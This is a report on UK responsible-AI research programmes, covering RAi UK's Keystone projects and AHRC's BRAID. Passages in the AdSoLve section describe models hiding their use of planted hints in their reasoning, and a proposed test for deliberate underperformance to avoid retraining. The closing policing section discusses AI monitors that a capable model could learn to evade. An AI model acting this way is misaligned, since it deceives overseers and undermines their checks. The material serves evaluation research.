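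The numbers are less lopsided than the headline suggests. Existential risk, alignment and control, and advanced AI add up to 9.4%, more than misinformation, although this is an upper limit because some answers count under several headings. Malicious use came first. Its worst forms are also a frontier safety concern, but few people who worried about misuse said what kind they meant.

The question was also about a person's greatest worry, not how likely a catastrophe is or how much anyone should spend to prevent one. A researcher could put the chance of disaster at 5%, think that alarmingly high, and still worry more about misinformation at the next election.

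### Training, fellowships and later grants

RAi UK funded six skills projects from September 2024. Their work includes an A-to-Z picture book about AI for primary schools, cartoons that secondary pupils helped to create, and a computer club where young refugees learned to recognise AI-generated misinformation. A handbook on teaching AI went to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025. The most widely used result is probably the Open University's set of eight free online courses on generative AI and the law, which has had more than 56,000 views. The courses are for lawyers, advice workers and people who represent themselves in court.

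Before commissioning these projects, RAi UK's staff searched for existing training in responsible AI and found 250 resources. Many had "responsible AI" as a keyword but covered only technical topics, with no explanation of what made them responsible.

RAi UK also runs small projects led by its own early-career researchers. In June 2024 it brought 27 researchers together for a sandpit and asked them how responsible AI could bring "delight, flourishing and fulfilment" to people and societies. They came up with projects on robots in healthcare, artists' stories about AI, and culturally sensitive ways of writing prompts. Because the question was about benefits, it was unlikely to produce proposals on dangers such as bioweapons.

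The enterprise fellowships, which opened in October 2024, help academics start companies. RAi UK awarded three. Zoe Kourtzi's project predicts dementia at an early stage, and David Elizondo's detects damaged fruit to reduce waste in banana processing. Lars Kunze is developing PACER, a service that analyses data from "black box" recorders in autonomous systems to explain accidents and anticipate new ones. PACER is the only one of the three mainly about safety, and it belongs to the same line of research as the TAS work on robots and vehicles.

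A further call in October 2025 led to 11 collaboration grants worth close to £200,000 in total, about £18,000 each. RAi UK set four priorities: the sustainability of AI, the costs and benefits of deploying it, skills, and engineering. One team is evaluating software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients, and another is studying how AI might affect the gender pay gap. Carsten Maple's group at the University of Warwick is working on frameworks for national AI governance with partners that include Singapore's AI Safety Institute. This grant has the most direct link to the bodies that test advanced models, though its subject is governance.

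### Twelve clusters, and the frontier debate

RAi UK sorts its projects into 12 thematic clusters, which it also developed through the town halls and roundtables:

- AI fairness and bias
- culture
- data quality
- education and skills
- infrastructure
- labour and jobs
- public attitudes
- quality of life
- regulation, policy and law
- society and public services
- sustainability
- verification

None of RAi UK's themes is alignment, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The closest is verification, which RAi UK defines as formal mathematical checking. In the index of the first 23 projects, only two are labelled as verification, DOMINOS and the Keystone project on auditing. Eighteen are labelled as fairness and bias, but RAi UK also uses that label for explainability, transparency and trustworthiness in general.

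These labels are a rough guide, since a project on a frontier danger could come under "regulation, policy and law". But if the programme's organisers had expected to fund work on loss of control, they would probably have included a heading for it.

RAi UK's leaders were much more involved in the debate about frontier AI than its grant-funded projects were. In autumn 2023 RAi UK co-founded the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the AI Safety Summit. The summit was mainly for governments and invited organisations, and the Fringe gave universities, companies and civil society a place to discuss a wider range of risks and benefits. RAi UK ensured that the resulting white paper included academic opinions. It was also a partner when the Fringe met again in 2024, after the Seoul summit. Wendy Hall and Muffy Calder, who led RAi UK's skills work, gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into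 large language models.

Ramchurn was a Senior Adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped to write. The report, published in January 2025, covers the risks of advanced AI and ways to manage them. Ramchurn's own focus was the sustainability of AI rather than its capabilities or control.

At its first meeting in October 2025, RAi UK's new International Ambassadors Council discussed a network to connect research institutions with AI safety institutes, and proposed joint testing. In September 2026 Aled Lloyd Owen, with Ramchurn, Neff and Hall, published a post on RAi UK's website about Anthropic and AISI. According to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving AISI access beforehand, although comparable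 American organisations had it. The post's title calls this "the end of the road for mutual collaboration on frontier AI assessment".

RAi UK's leaders follow frontier testing closely and have strong opinions about it, but their research plans for 2026 were about other topics: start-ups and business adoption, AI in the NHS, public skills, policing and defence, and better ways to measure AI performance. The NHS work includes a network of more than 60 "champions", staff who promote the responsible use of AI in their own organisations.

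### What RAi UK counts as its results

The 2025 annual report from Responsible AI UK lists 157 publications, 36 influences on policy, 103 collaborations, 432 public engagement activities and £1.9 million in further funding as of August 2025, a little over two years into the grant. The figures come from Researchfish, an online system researchers use to report the results of their grants to funders.

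These totals are good evidence of activity but weaker evidence of what the money achieved, because researchers choose what to enter and each item counts equally. An "influence on policy" can be a contribution to a consultation or a clause in a European standard. The financial figures also depend on the method. Elsewhere in the same annual report, RAi UK estimates that it secured at least £3 million in follow-on funding, more than 50% higher than the Researchfish figure.

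The totals overstate what RAi UK's own money produced, because some of the results relied on earlier work. DOMINOS lists a Distinguished Paper Award from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering among its achievements. The conference took place in April 2024 and the project had begun in February, so the researchers had probably done most of the work before RAi UK funded them. The emulated empathy standard of 2024 also built on years of earlier work. This is normal in research, and the Impact Accelerator existed to build on earlier projects.

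By November 2026 RAi UK listed 345 publications on its website, more than twice the August 2025 total. The website may count differently from Researchfish, but a sharp rise is plausible because the Keystone projects started only in 2024 and academic papers take time. Recent publications cover healthcare, independent living and risks at work. One of the newest, from November 2026, is about preference optimisation, a family of methods for training a model on judgements about which of its answers are better. AI companies use these methods to align their language models and to make them more useful.

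## Three large projects on language models, auditing and policing

RAi UK put £10.5 million, most of the money it has distributed, into its three Keystone projects. Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve, which studies the limits of large language models in medicine and law. The University of Glasgow leads PHAWM, whose goal is for people with no training in AI to audit AI systems. Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, which studies what happens when police and courts rely on AI tools whose outputs are uncertain.

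### What the call asked for

RAi UK published the full call, *Keystone Projects* (2023), on 30 November 2023, with expressions of interest due by 15 December. The teams it then invited had until 16 February 2024 to submit a full proposal, for work that had to begin by 1 May and could last up to 47 months. RAi UK would invite only one full proposal per university, and a researcher could appear in only one bid. These rules spread the money among more people, as RAi UK intended, but the short timetable must have favoured teams that already worked together.

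Each team had to combine technical and non-technical disciplines, work with partners outside universities and set up an independent advisory board. It also had to reserve 20% of its funding and researchers' time for joint work with other Keystone projects, the AI hubs and other UKRI programmes. The reserved funding comes to about £2.1 million across the three grants.

Reviewers gave most weight to the quality of a proposal and its fit with RAi UK's vision, which was to help responsible AI "power benefits for everyday life". The theme on harms mentioned misuse and malicious interference, but none of the winning projects studied AI-assisted cyberattacks. A team that wanted to do so would have had to present the work as a benefit to everyday life and recruit social scientists, lawyers or philosophers.

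The University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) announced the results on 8 May 2024. The three awards exceeded the advertised total maximum by half a million pounds because each was at or near the per-project ceiling of £3.5 million. Queen Mary University of London reports its award at full cost, £4.38 million.

### AdSoLve: building a benchmark for medicine and law

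Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary, leads AdSoLve. Her team argues that the usual tests of language models measure the wrong thing. RAi UK's *AdSoLve* gives the example of GPT-4, which scored 20 points above average on sample questions from the American medical licensing exam. Picking the right option in an exam is very different from diagnosing a patient or following one over months.

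AdSoLve plans to base its benchmark on the work that language models will be used for. The team first turns regulations and ethical principles into criteria, such as privacy, factual accuracy, inclusivity and awareness of the situation. Doctors, lawyers and other users then help define each criterion for their own work. At its launch event, AdSoLve (2024) presented diagrams for cancer diagnosis, mental health and legal support that linked users' requirements to criteria, and the criteria to metrics and small subtasks. The team plans to reuse suitable tests from existing benchmarks.

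In an invented example, a therapist reading an AI summary of a session needs to know whether the client mentioned self-harm. The criterion is factual accuracy. The task is to summarise transcripts in which experts have marked every such mention, and the metric is the share of those mentions that appear in the summary. A second metric would count mentions in the summary that are not in the transcript.

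Participants at the launch also pointed out that some errors matter more than others, so a benchmark needs to weight them. Suppose one legal AI system makes ten spelling mistakes in a set of documents, while another makes only two errors, both invented court cases. If every error counts equally, the second system scores better. With a penalty of 1 point for a spelling mistake and 20 for an invented case, the first system loses 10 points and the second loses 40. A judge and a busy solicitor might choose different weights.

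By July 2025 the team had a platform to show lawyers. According to AdSoLve's *Workshop Overview* (2025), the platform groups tasks, datasets and metrics into modular bundles that users can run as they are or rearrange to suit their needs. Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary project to tackle risks of ChatGPT-like systems* lists the NHS, Microsoft, Accenture, Bloomberg and Canon Medical among the partners meant to keep the tests realistic.

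At the same workshop, Tara Waters described a rival effort that already had results, the Vals Legal AI Report, for which ten American law firms supplied the data. AI products beat the lawyers' baseline at analysing, summarising and answering questions about documents, while lawyers did better at marking up contracts and at research in American company filings. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, so the results may overstate how well the products perform.

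RAi UK does not yet list AdSoLve's benchmark among the project's publications, and the findings so far come from separate papers. The list needs some care because it includes papers on screening photocatalysts and modelling blood flow in the aorta, which have little to do with the limits of language models.

Existing evaluations leave a gap for the benchmark to fill. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which Liakata co-wrote, reviewed 135 papers from the main archive of language-processing research. Half relied only on standard automatic scores, such as accuracy or word overlap with a reference text. Just over half had no human evaluation, and about a third did not discuss the limits of their evaluation. The review proposes four questions for any AI tool for mental health: whether it does what it should, does so consistently, is usable in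 practice, and keeps working as patients and language change. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate language models for legal work.

### A language model against psychology students

In the AdSoLve study *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, Klein, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could turn a person's posts on TalkLife, a peer-support site, into a summary that a clinician could use. They chose Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, because its weights are open and they could use it without compromising users' privacy.

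In the simplest version, Llama read all the posts and wrote the summary in one step. In the other two, Llama first picked out clinically relevant phrases. Then either Llama or a specialised network called a variational autoencoder condensed the posts around those phrases, and Llama turned the result into a clinical summary.

Three graduate students in clinical psychology wrote summaries of the same 30 sets of posts. They then rated, from 1 to 5, the three AI summaries and one by a fellow student, without knowing who or what had written each.

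| Author of the summary | Factual consistency | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| Llama 2 with the autoencoder | 3.35 | 3.28 |
| Llama 2 alone, in steps | 3.08 | 3.38 |

The students' lead in factual consistency was statistically significant, but their lead in usefulness over these two versions was not. The one-go version was clearly less useful than everything else. (The paper's abstract credits the autoencoder with beating Llama alone on usefulness. Its own figures show the reverse, and the difference is too small to mean anything.)

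Two other clinicians compared the summaries of four timelines in detail. They found that the AI summaries covered more but were more generic. The AI summaries included things the students had left out, such as an aggressive way of communicating. But in one case a student had explained how a person's wish for closeness and memory of being hurt led to anger and then self-harm, while the AI summary described the relationship blandly. The two stepwise versions also produced more similar summaries of different people, with a single-word overlap of nearly 0.5, compared with 0.28 for the students.

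This is a small study, and the posts came from a forum used mainly by teenage girls struggling with self-harm. The bigger problem is that Llama 2 dates from 2023. Klein and colleagues ask whether the gap in accuracy might reveal an inherent limit of language modelling, but that can't be settled with results from one medium-sized model that has since been replaced many times. The scores are now mostly of historical interest. The test is still good, because a researcher could put in a current model and keep the timelines, the students' summaries and the blind ratings.

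### Does a model's reasoning explain its answer?

Another AdSoLve paper is much closer to the concerns of frontier safety. Many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, though readers may assume they do. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using five sets of multiple-choice questions that ranged from common sense to graduate-level science.

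They first measured whether the reasoning affected the answer. Let *A* be the model's final answer, *P* the question and *r₁* to *rᵢ* the first *i* steps of reasoning. The model's confidence after step *i* is

*cᵢ* = probability of *A*, given *P* and *r₁*, …, *rᵢ*.

If the model's confidence starts at 0.9 and stays there, the reasoning made little difference to the result. A rise from 0.3 to 0.9 suggests that the result depended on the reasoning.

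How often models changed their initial answer depended heavily on their training. "Distilled" models, which learn from reasoning written by a stronger model, did so in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning (in which training rewards good results). When the reinforcement learning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the chat models to correct a mistake.

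The second experiment tested honesty, or "faithfulness", by planting a hint towards a randomly chosen answer. In one version, the question ended with a remark that a Stanford professor thinks that answer is correct. In the other, the researchers put the answer in a block of metadata before the question. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its written reasoning as unfaithful if it never acknowledged using the hint. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether it had.

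Unfaithful reasoning can still influence a model's answer. In some distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer rose step by step while the text left out the hint. In the reasoning models, confidence was high and steady from the start, even when the text credited the hint, so reasoning can also explain an answer without influencing it. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning has to check both whether the reasoning influences the answer and whether it explains the answer.

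The percentages were measured on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models from 2024 and 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The hint test is easy to use on current models because it needs only the model's answers and written reasoning. The confidence measure is harder to use because it requires the probability of each answer option and a way to interrupt the model partway, and companies often give outsiders neither.

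A test for severe risks would need a hint with something at stake. Researchers could give a model a long task, leave a note among its files saying that a high score on a certain safety test will lead to retraining, and check whether its score drops and whether its reasoning mentions the note. They would need the raw reasoning rather than a summary, and some way to tell whether the model had recognised the note as a test. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest extending their work to planning and agents. A clean result would still cover only the kinds of hint that researchers had tested.

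AdSoLve's wider benchmark would need larger changes. Its experts would have to come from biosecurity or cybersecurity instead of clinics and law firms, and they would have to push the model hard, with tools and repeated attempts, as a malicious user would. The number of tests would also be a problem, because a model that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). That rate may be tolerable for a summary that a lawyer will check, but it is far too high for instructions on making a weapon when millions of people can use the model.

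### PHAWM: audits by people who are not AI experts

Simone Stumpf at Glasgow leads Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, or PHAWM. The project starts from the view that AI experts do nearly all the checking of AI systems. The Digital Humanities Institute's *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies* calls this checking haphazard and unsystematic, and cites failures such as invented legal precedents and gender bias in hiring software. Stumpf told UKRI that the project would finish with a "workbench" of software tools, so that people without a background in AI could take part in audits and make informed decisions.

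In the team's prototype method, an instigator asks for an audit and auditors carry it out. The method's basic unit is an "event", meaning something the AI application causes that may affect a person, a group or an organisation. Each event has one or more metrics. The example below, which is invented along with its numbers, shows how an audit might go at a museum that wants a generative model to write its catalogue entries. Cultural heritage is one of the fields PHAWM works in.

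1. The museum, as instigator, describes the application and what it is for. It recruits auditors, including an archivist, some visitors and members of a community that appears in old photographs.
2. The auditors name an event that worries them: the model describes a photograph and gives the community the wrong name.
3. They list who could suffer from this. The community comes first, then researchers who search the catalogue, then the museum's reputation.
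4. They choose a metric, the share of entries with a wrong name, and decide that more than 3% would be unacceptable.
5. They check 200 entries and find 18 errors, or 9%. Fourteen of these are among the 50 photographs of that community, a rate of 28%. The other 150 photographs have four errors, just under 3%.
6. They report that the model is usable for most of the collection but not for those 50 photographs. They repeat the audit when the museum changes the model.

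An outside engineer could have done the counting in step 5. The auditors' contribution was to choose the event, because an engineer might not have known that the name was wrong or that it mattered.

The PHAWM team tried participatory auditing on search engines in a workshop and published the results in 2026. Participants examined ranked search results and discussed the rankings' possible effects. The researchers sorted their concerns into four categories: effects on what people come to know, on how groups appear, on the search infrastructure, and on society in the longer term. Participants also repeatedly asked to see more of the system, including the documents it searched and the logic behind the ranking, and they wanted a way to seek redress.

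The most interesting finding concerned one of the rankers, a neural model that gave more convincing results. As the participants came to trust it, they looked less critically and missed manipulated results. This is awkward for a project that relies on users' judgement, and the team deserves credit for reporting it. One workshop can't establish how common the effect is, but it would probably persist with better models, because users have fewer reasons to check the results of a more fluent system.

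The complaints about particular search rankings will soon be out of date, as will any error rate for a particular text generator. The sequence of event, affected people and metric should remain useful because it does not depend on how the system works internally.

Participatory auditing has a more basic difficulty with severe risks, because it relies on the people affected being able to recognise the harm. A visitor can spot a wrong name, but very few people can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and sharing that advice with a public workshop would be unwise. An adapted audit would need vetted specialists, secure premises and access to the model without its usual safeguards. It would also need a check on the auditors, such as planting known faults in some of the outputs and counting how many they found. If they caught 6 of 20 planted faults, their failure to find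 others would be weak evidence that there were none.

Members of the public would still help choose the thresholds. PHAWM's approach of letting affected people set the limit would suit this decision, because it is not a technical question how much extra risk of a disaster is acceptable in return for a useful product.

### PROBabLE Futures: uncertain evidence in a chain

Marion Oswald, who had earlier studied a police ethics committee, leads PROBabLE Futures (Probabilistic AI Systems in Law Enforcement Futures) at Northumbria University. Probabilistic tools give estimates, for example that a face probably matches a photograph. Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures* identifies two problems: the people who receive an estimate often can't see or don't understand how uncertain it is, and one system's output may become another's input.

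In an example with invented numbers, police use face recognition on a crowd of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. The software correctly flags 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, producing 9 correct matches and about 100 false ones. A flagged person therefore has roughly an 8% chance of being on the list (9 out of 109), but the next system in the chain records only the word "match", without that probability.

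A second tool now scores the flagged people for risk. In its own trials, it rated 90% of wanted people and 10% of others as high risk. An officer who sees "high risk" beside a name may treat the rating as a second opinion, independent of the flag. If it were independent, about 8 of the 9 wanted people and 10 of the 100 others would get the rating, and the chance that a flagged person rated high risk is on the list would rise to about 45%.

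But suppose the second tool uses the match as one of its inputs and so rates everyone with a match as high risk. It has added no information, and the true chance is still 8%. If a language model later summarises the file for a prosecutor with the phrase "identified by two systems", the summary omits any clue that one score depended on the other.

The chain can fail even if no single tool malfunctions. The remedy is to pass on the 8% figure with the match and to record that the second score depends on the first. This is hard because someone has to know each tool's error rates in real use and roughly how many wanted people are in the crowd.

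It also requires someone to know which tools the police have. Taka, Lawal and colleagues (2025) set out to map these tools in an interim report on criminal justice in England and Wales. In *Fragmented Futures*, Lawal, Taka and colleagues describe police forces adopting AI quickly without clear national coordination. The National Police Chiefs' Council and others have issued plenty of guidance, but each force makes its own decisions. The result is uneven use, possible duplication and varying standards of oversight. A chain that crosses from one force to another could therefore be subject to quite different rules in each.

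Oswald's team also studies how people react to uncertain evidence. King's College London lists the project's methods as including mock trials with AI evidence, storytelling, an experimental oversight body and work on contested technology such as remote weapons scanning. The team has held its first mock trial on AI-generated evidence, according to Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures Holds Its First Mock Trial Exploring AI-Generated Evidence*. Mock trials are a sensible way to study the final stage, when a judge or jury has to decide what a probability means, because researchers could not reasonably experiment on real defendants.

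### The framework and the evidence to Parliament

The project's main promised product is a framework for using probabilistic AI in law enforcement while respecting people's rights. Northumbria University's *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection* suggests that the framework should change as technology and society do and draw on several disciplines. It also suggests that an oversight committee could combine experts with people who have experienced policing at first hand. These principles are reasonable but leave the hard decisions open, such as how certain a match must be before an officer can act on it.

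The project has already produced more practical work. RAi UK lists a checklist on responsible AI for policing, developed with the National Police Chiefs' Council in 2025. In May 2026, PROBabLE Futures (2026) published a policy brief on evaluating language models, which were only beginning to reach police forces when the project applied for funding.

In September 2025 the project also sent written evidence to an inquiry into AI regulation by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, saying that a new legal framework for AI, grounded in human rights, was urgently needed (Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald, 2025). This goes well beyond the government's 2023 white paper. Sarah Kiden gave the committee oral evidence on 29 October, but on a separate submission from RAi UK and a project on citizen-centred AI, according to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

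The map of police tools will need constant updating, and any conclusion about how well language models handle case files depends on which models are used. But the calculation of how errors combine across a chain of tools applies to any sequence of tools with known error rates, old or new.

It also applies to monitoring frontier models. Suppose a company uses one AI system to monitor another, and one action in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones would give about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Staff handling these alarms all day would soon stop taking them seriously. A second monitor would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

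Evaluating a monitor for AI systems would be harder than evaluating face recognition in policing. A police force can estimate from its records how many people in a crowd are likely to be wanted, but no comparable record exists of AI systems trying to escape human control. The monitor's errors may also not be random, because a capable model might learn what its monitor detects and avoid it, whereas a wanted person rarely knows how face recognition works. Researchers would have to measure the monitor's error rates against a model that was trying to evade it.

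The mock trial would be easier to adapt. Executives or officials deciding whether to release a model would take the place of the jury. The researchers would give them a safety report in which two tests share a hidden flaw, and see whether anyone asks if the results are independent.

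## Bridging Responsible AI Divides: arts and humanities research on AI

Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) is AHRC's £15.9 million programme on AI, which funded Marion Oswald's earlier study of a police ethics committee. Its directors at the University of Edinburgh are Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data and computers, and Shannon Vallor, the philosopher who also held a TAS grant on responsibility. Their main partners are the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC's research department. BRAID has about half as much money as RAi UK, but it is a big commitment for AHRC. Its average annual budget over six years is about 4% of what the council planned to spend in 2023–24.

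UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* describes the "divides" in the name as mainly those between universities, industry, policymakers and regulators. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the field that BRAID published, add divides between academic disciplines, professions and communities. They see a particularly wide divide over the word "responsible". Moral and legal philosophers have long written about responsibility with some rigour, while companies began using "responsible AI" around 2017 as a reassuring name for their work on fairness, privacy and safety. Little of the philosophy reaches the companies. Tollon and Vallor worry about "ethics-washing", in which a firm uses the label to cover for irresponsible conduct.

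### The money and the end date

BRAID began as a smaller programme with a different name. In UKRI's 2022 call, *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, AHRC offered £3.5 million over three years for a director and team. AHRC required every bidder to include the Ada Lovelace Institute and reserved at least £288,000 a year for it. The institute was therefore guaranteed a role in choosing the programme's themes, topics and sectors before AHRC had appointed a director.

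In February 2024, on the day it announced the AI hubs, UKRI confirmed another £7.6 million for a second phase of BRAID (*£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*).

| Part of the programme | Sum |
|---|---|
| Directors' team and core work, from 2022 | £3.5 million |
| Ten scoping projects, 2024 | £2 million (later given as £2.2 million) |
| First 17 fellowships, 2024 | £2.4 million |
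| Second phase, including the demonstrators | £7.6 million |

These sums add up to between £15.5 million and £15.7 million, so all four are almost certainly part of the £15.9 million. The £3.5 million for the demonstrator projects comes from the second phase and happens to equal the original budget for the directors' team. Seven joint projects with American researchers, which began in 2025, are harder to classify. UKRI's *AHRC BRAID DOT* offered up to £150,000 for the British side of each, or up to about £1 million altogether, but UKRI had not listed them as part of the second phase. A £9 million EPSRC scheme for British and American researchers, also announced that February, is separate.

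*Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, a page from Design Informatics, the Edinburgh institute that Luger helps to run, gives the project's end date as 30 November 2028. UKRI's page, last updated on 26 October 2026, gives May 2029, which is the better date to use because it is newer and comes from the funder. The project was originally planned to last six years, and AHRC seems to have extended it by about six months.

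### Fellows in newsrooms, galleries and software firms

Each BRAID fellow is an academic working on a problem with an organisation outside the university. The first 17 received an average of about £140,000. Judging by the list in the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*, 12 of them work on the arts, heritage or the media. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge is studying what generative AI means for novelists and their publishers. Nick Bryan-Kinns of the University of the Arts London is working with the BBC on AI tools whose workings creative staff can understand.

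The other five fellowships cover medicine, energy, governance, marginalised communities and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Microsoft Research is the partner for three of them. UKRI now counts 25 fellowships in total.

### Three scoping projects

Each scoping project was meant to find out what responsible AI means in one particular setting, such as secondary schools, museums with colonial collections, or city streets with driverless vehicles and surveillance cameras. Each had six months, starting in February 2024, and could have a total cost of up to £312,500. Three of the projects show how much the results varied.

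Oswald's research concerned West Midlands Police, whose data laboratory builds tools such as a system for forecasting who is likely to reoffend. Since 2019, a committee that includes lawyers, data scientists and lay members has advised on the lab's projects. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023), the committee considers whether each project is scientifically valid and proportionate, and the chief constable and commissioner promise to take account of its recommendations. They can still reject its advice, and the committee has no budget or powers of its own.

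*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) drew on 26 interviews and the committee's minutes. Most interviewees thought the scrutiny was meaningful, and one from the police side said the committee raised questions the lab had not thought of. For example, when the lab presented predictions of where knife crime was likely, members asked whether officers would use them to justify Section 60 orders, which allow the police to search people without suspicion.

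The study also found serious gaps. The data scientists who presented a tool could not always say how officers would use it, because they had no control over its use. In July 2021 the committee complained that it could not judge the ethics of a model without this information. Interviewees were also concerned that projects did not come back to the committee once the police were using them, so members had little chance to learn whether their advice had worked. The minutes mention the right to a fair trial and the right to life only once each, although the committee reviews tools that predict crime.

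Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so she was partly assessing her own work, as she and her colleagues openly state. Their criticisms are specific enough to be credible. They recommend that other forces give such committees a clear role, proper administrative support and real community representation, and that operational officers attend to explain how they will use each tool. A report from the West Midlands Ethics Panel shows that reviews of the force's technology continue and now cover large language models, but the chief constable and commissioner still make their own decisions.

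The second project, Framing Responsible AI Implementation and Management (FRAIM), had more visible results. Denis Newman-Griffis at the University of Sheffield led the project, working with four partners that were writing their own AI policies: the British Library, Sheffield City Council, the technology firm Eviden and the Open Data Institute. The researchers studied how such organisations turn broad statements about responsible AI into instructions for daily work. The arts group Blast Theory joined as artists in residence and made *Constant Washing Machine*, an interactive installation about the same problem.

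FRAIM reports that its work informed the AI policies of the British Library and Sheffield City Council, though "informed" could mean anything from a rewritten policy to a useful conversation. The council's policy, still forthcoming when the team wrote, was to cover more than 9,000 staff. The team then took its recommendations to Barnsley, Rotherham, Doncaster and the regional mayor's authority. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee cited the recommendations in a 2025 report on the government's use of AI. In September 2025 the project won the only award at a new national conference on AI research. This is a lot for a grant of at most £250,000, even if the project's influence on the two policies was small.

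The third project was about digital twins, computer models of real things, such as a bridge or a patient's heart, that take in new data as the original changes. Christopher Burr at the Alan Turing Institute already had a platform for what he calls trustworthy and ethical assurance. Developers use it to set out a claim about a system and the evidence for it, so that others can examine both. For a digital twin of a hospital, the claim might be that its forecasts treat all groups of patients fairly. That claim would rest on smaller ones, such as that the data include enough patients from each group, and each would need evidence.

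The grant was for turning this platform into an open-source tool that a community of users could develop. None of the demonstrators that AHRC later funded continues this work. Of the three scoping projects, this one came closest to the TAS programme's engineering work, and its method would be the easiest to reuse for a frontier model. A claim that a model can't help a novice make a weapon also needs to be supported by smaller claims and evidence.

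### The demonstrators and other work since 2025

UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators* asked each demonstrator team to test an approach to responsible AI in a real setting, with at least two partners outside universities. AHRC planned to fund about five demonstrators but funded three, each for three years from early 2025.

UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* gives the cost of the three projects as £3.5 million. This exceeds the call's cap on full cost, which was £1.1 million per project, or £3.3 million for three, and AHRC normally pays only 80% of the full cost. The announced sum may include increases for inflation or money from partners, whom the call required to contribute.

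Performance, Participation, Provenance and Reward (P3R) is about live music. Jen Parker-Starbuck at Royal Holloway, University of London, leads it with the University of Surrey, Abertay University and the National Film and Television School. The team wants to give musicians tools to track how others use their performances, so that the musicians are credited and paid. It also hopes to help small venues, many of which are closing.

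Lydia Farina at the University of Nottingham leads the second demonstrator, which develops an area she explored in a scoping project. Her team, which includes the National Archives, is investigating how AI could help preserve complex artworks and perform or exhibit them again. Archives struggle to keep works such as a dance piece that survives only as notes and video. AI could fill in the missing parts, but someone then has to decide whether the result is still the artist's work.

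The third, Sustainable AI Futures, concerns the environmental effects of AI. Bath Spa University leads it with partners that include Greenpixie, Green Coding Solutions and the British Science Fiction Association. The researchers are studying policy, code and data, and physical infrastructure, and plan a toolkit for each.

There is little evidence yet on which to judge these projects. On its page of October 2026, well over halfway through the grants, UKRI still describes what the demonstrators "will seek" to do. P3R will be the easiest to assess, because the test is whether musicians receive money through its tools.

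Other parts of BRAID have completed more work. In August 2025, BRAID exhibited seven artworks about AI at the Edinburgh festivals in a show called *Tipping Point*. BRAID (2025) also published its researchers' joint response to the government's consultation on copyright and AI. One of the scoping projects, CREAATIF, had already found signs that generative AI was doing more harm than good to people in creative jobs. Also in 2025, BRAID and the British Academy set up seven fellowships for researchers to work on policy in government departments and agencies, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*.

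### The case for history, ethics and art

BRAID's directors, Vallor and Luger (2023), made their case most directly in *A shrinking path to safety*, an Edinburgh Futures Institute essay written for the AI Safety Summit. They were responding to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, which was hiring technical experts as fast as it could. They accepted that the government needed these experts, but argued that technical expertise alone could not make AI safe.

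Much of the evidence is historical. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. The designers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, did not make sure the devices were accurate on dark skin. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the devices often missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients. In both cases the specification was wrong, and the product probably met it.

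These are good examples of narrow expertise doing harm, but the missing experts were mainly physiologists, doctors and statisticians, and neither failure needed a philosopher or an artist to fix it. Vallor and Luger also overstate their case when they credit interdisciplinary teams with almost all of the most effective AI safety tools. By their own account, red-teaming came from cybersecurity. Two computer scientists, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, wrote *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit showing that facial recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women.

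The ethical argument is stronger. One aim of the summit was to prevent a loss of control over advanced systems that would leave them out of line with "our values and intentions". Vallor and Luger ask whose values and intentions those are, and who decides which harms are significant. An engineer can measure how often a model refuses a request, but not whether refusing was right when reasonable people disagree. Vallor and Luger also point out that safety can conflict with justice or civil liberty, and that somebody has to weigh safety against them.

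Tollon and Vallor's artistic example is *The Library of Missing Datasets* (2016) by Mimi Onuoha, which consists of filing cabinets full of empty folders with labels such as "publicly available gun trace data". The work makes people think about data that nobody collected, whereas a technician checking a dataset for errors looks at what is in it. Tollon and Vallor also argue that technical methods give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and damaged property, than to humiliation or injustice.

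Their most ambitious claim is that art and culture can change the direction of a technology. They say the environmental movement, led by writers, filmmakers and artists as well as scientists, set off this century's advances in clean energy. This is surely partly true, but subsidies and mass production also made solar panels cheap, and it would be very hard to work out how much of the progress was due to a book or a film.

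### Principles that developers can ignore

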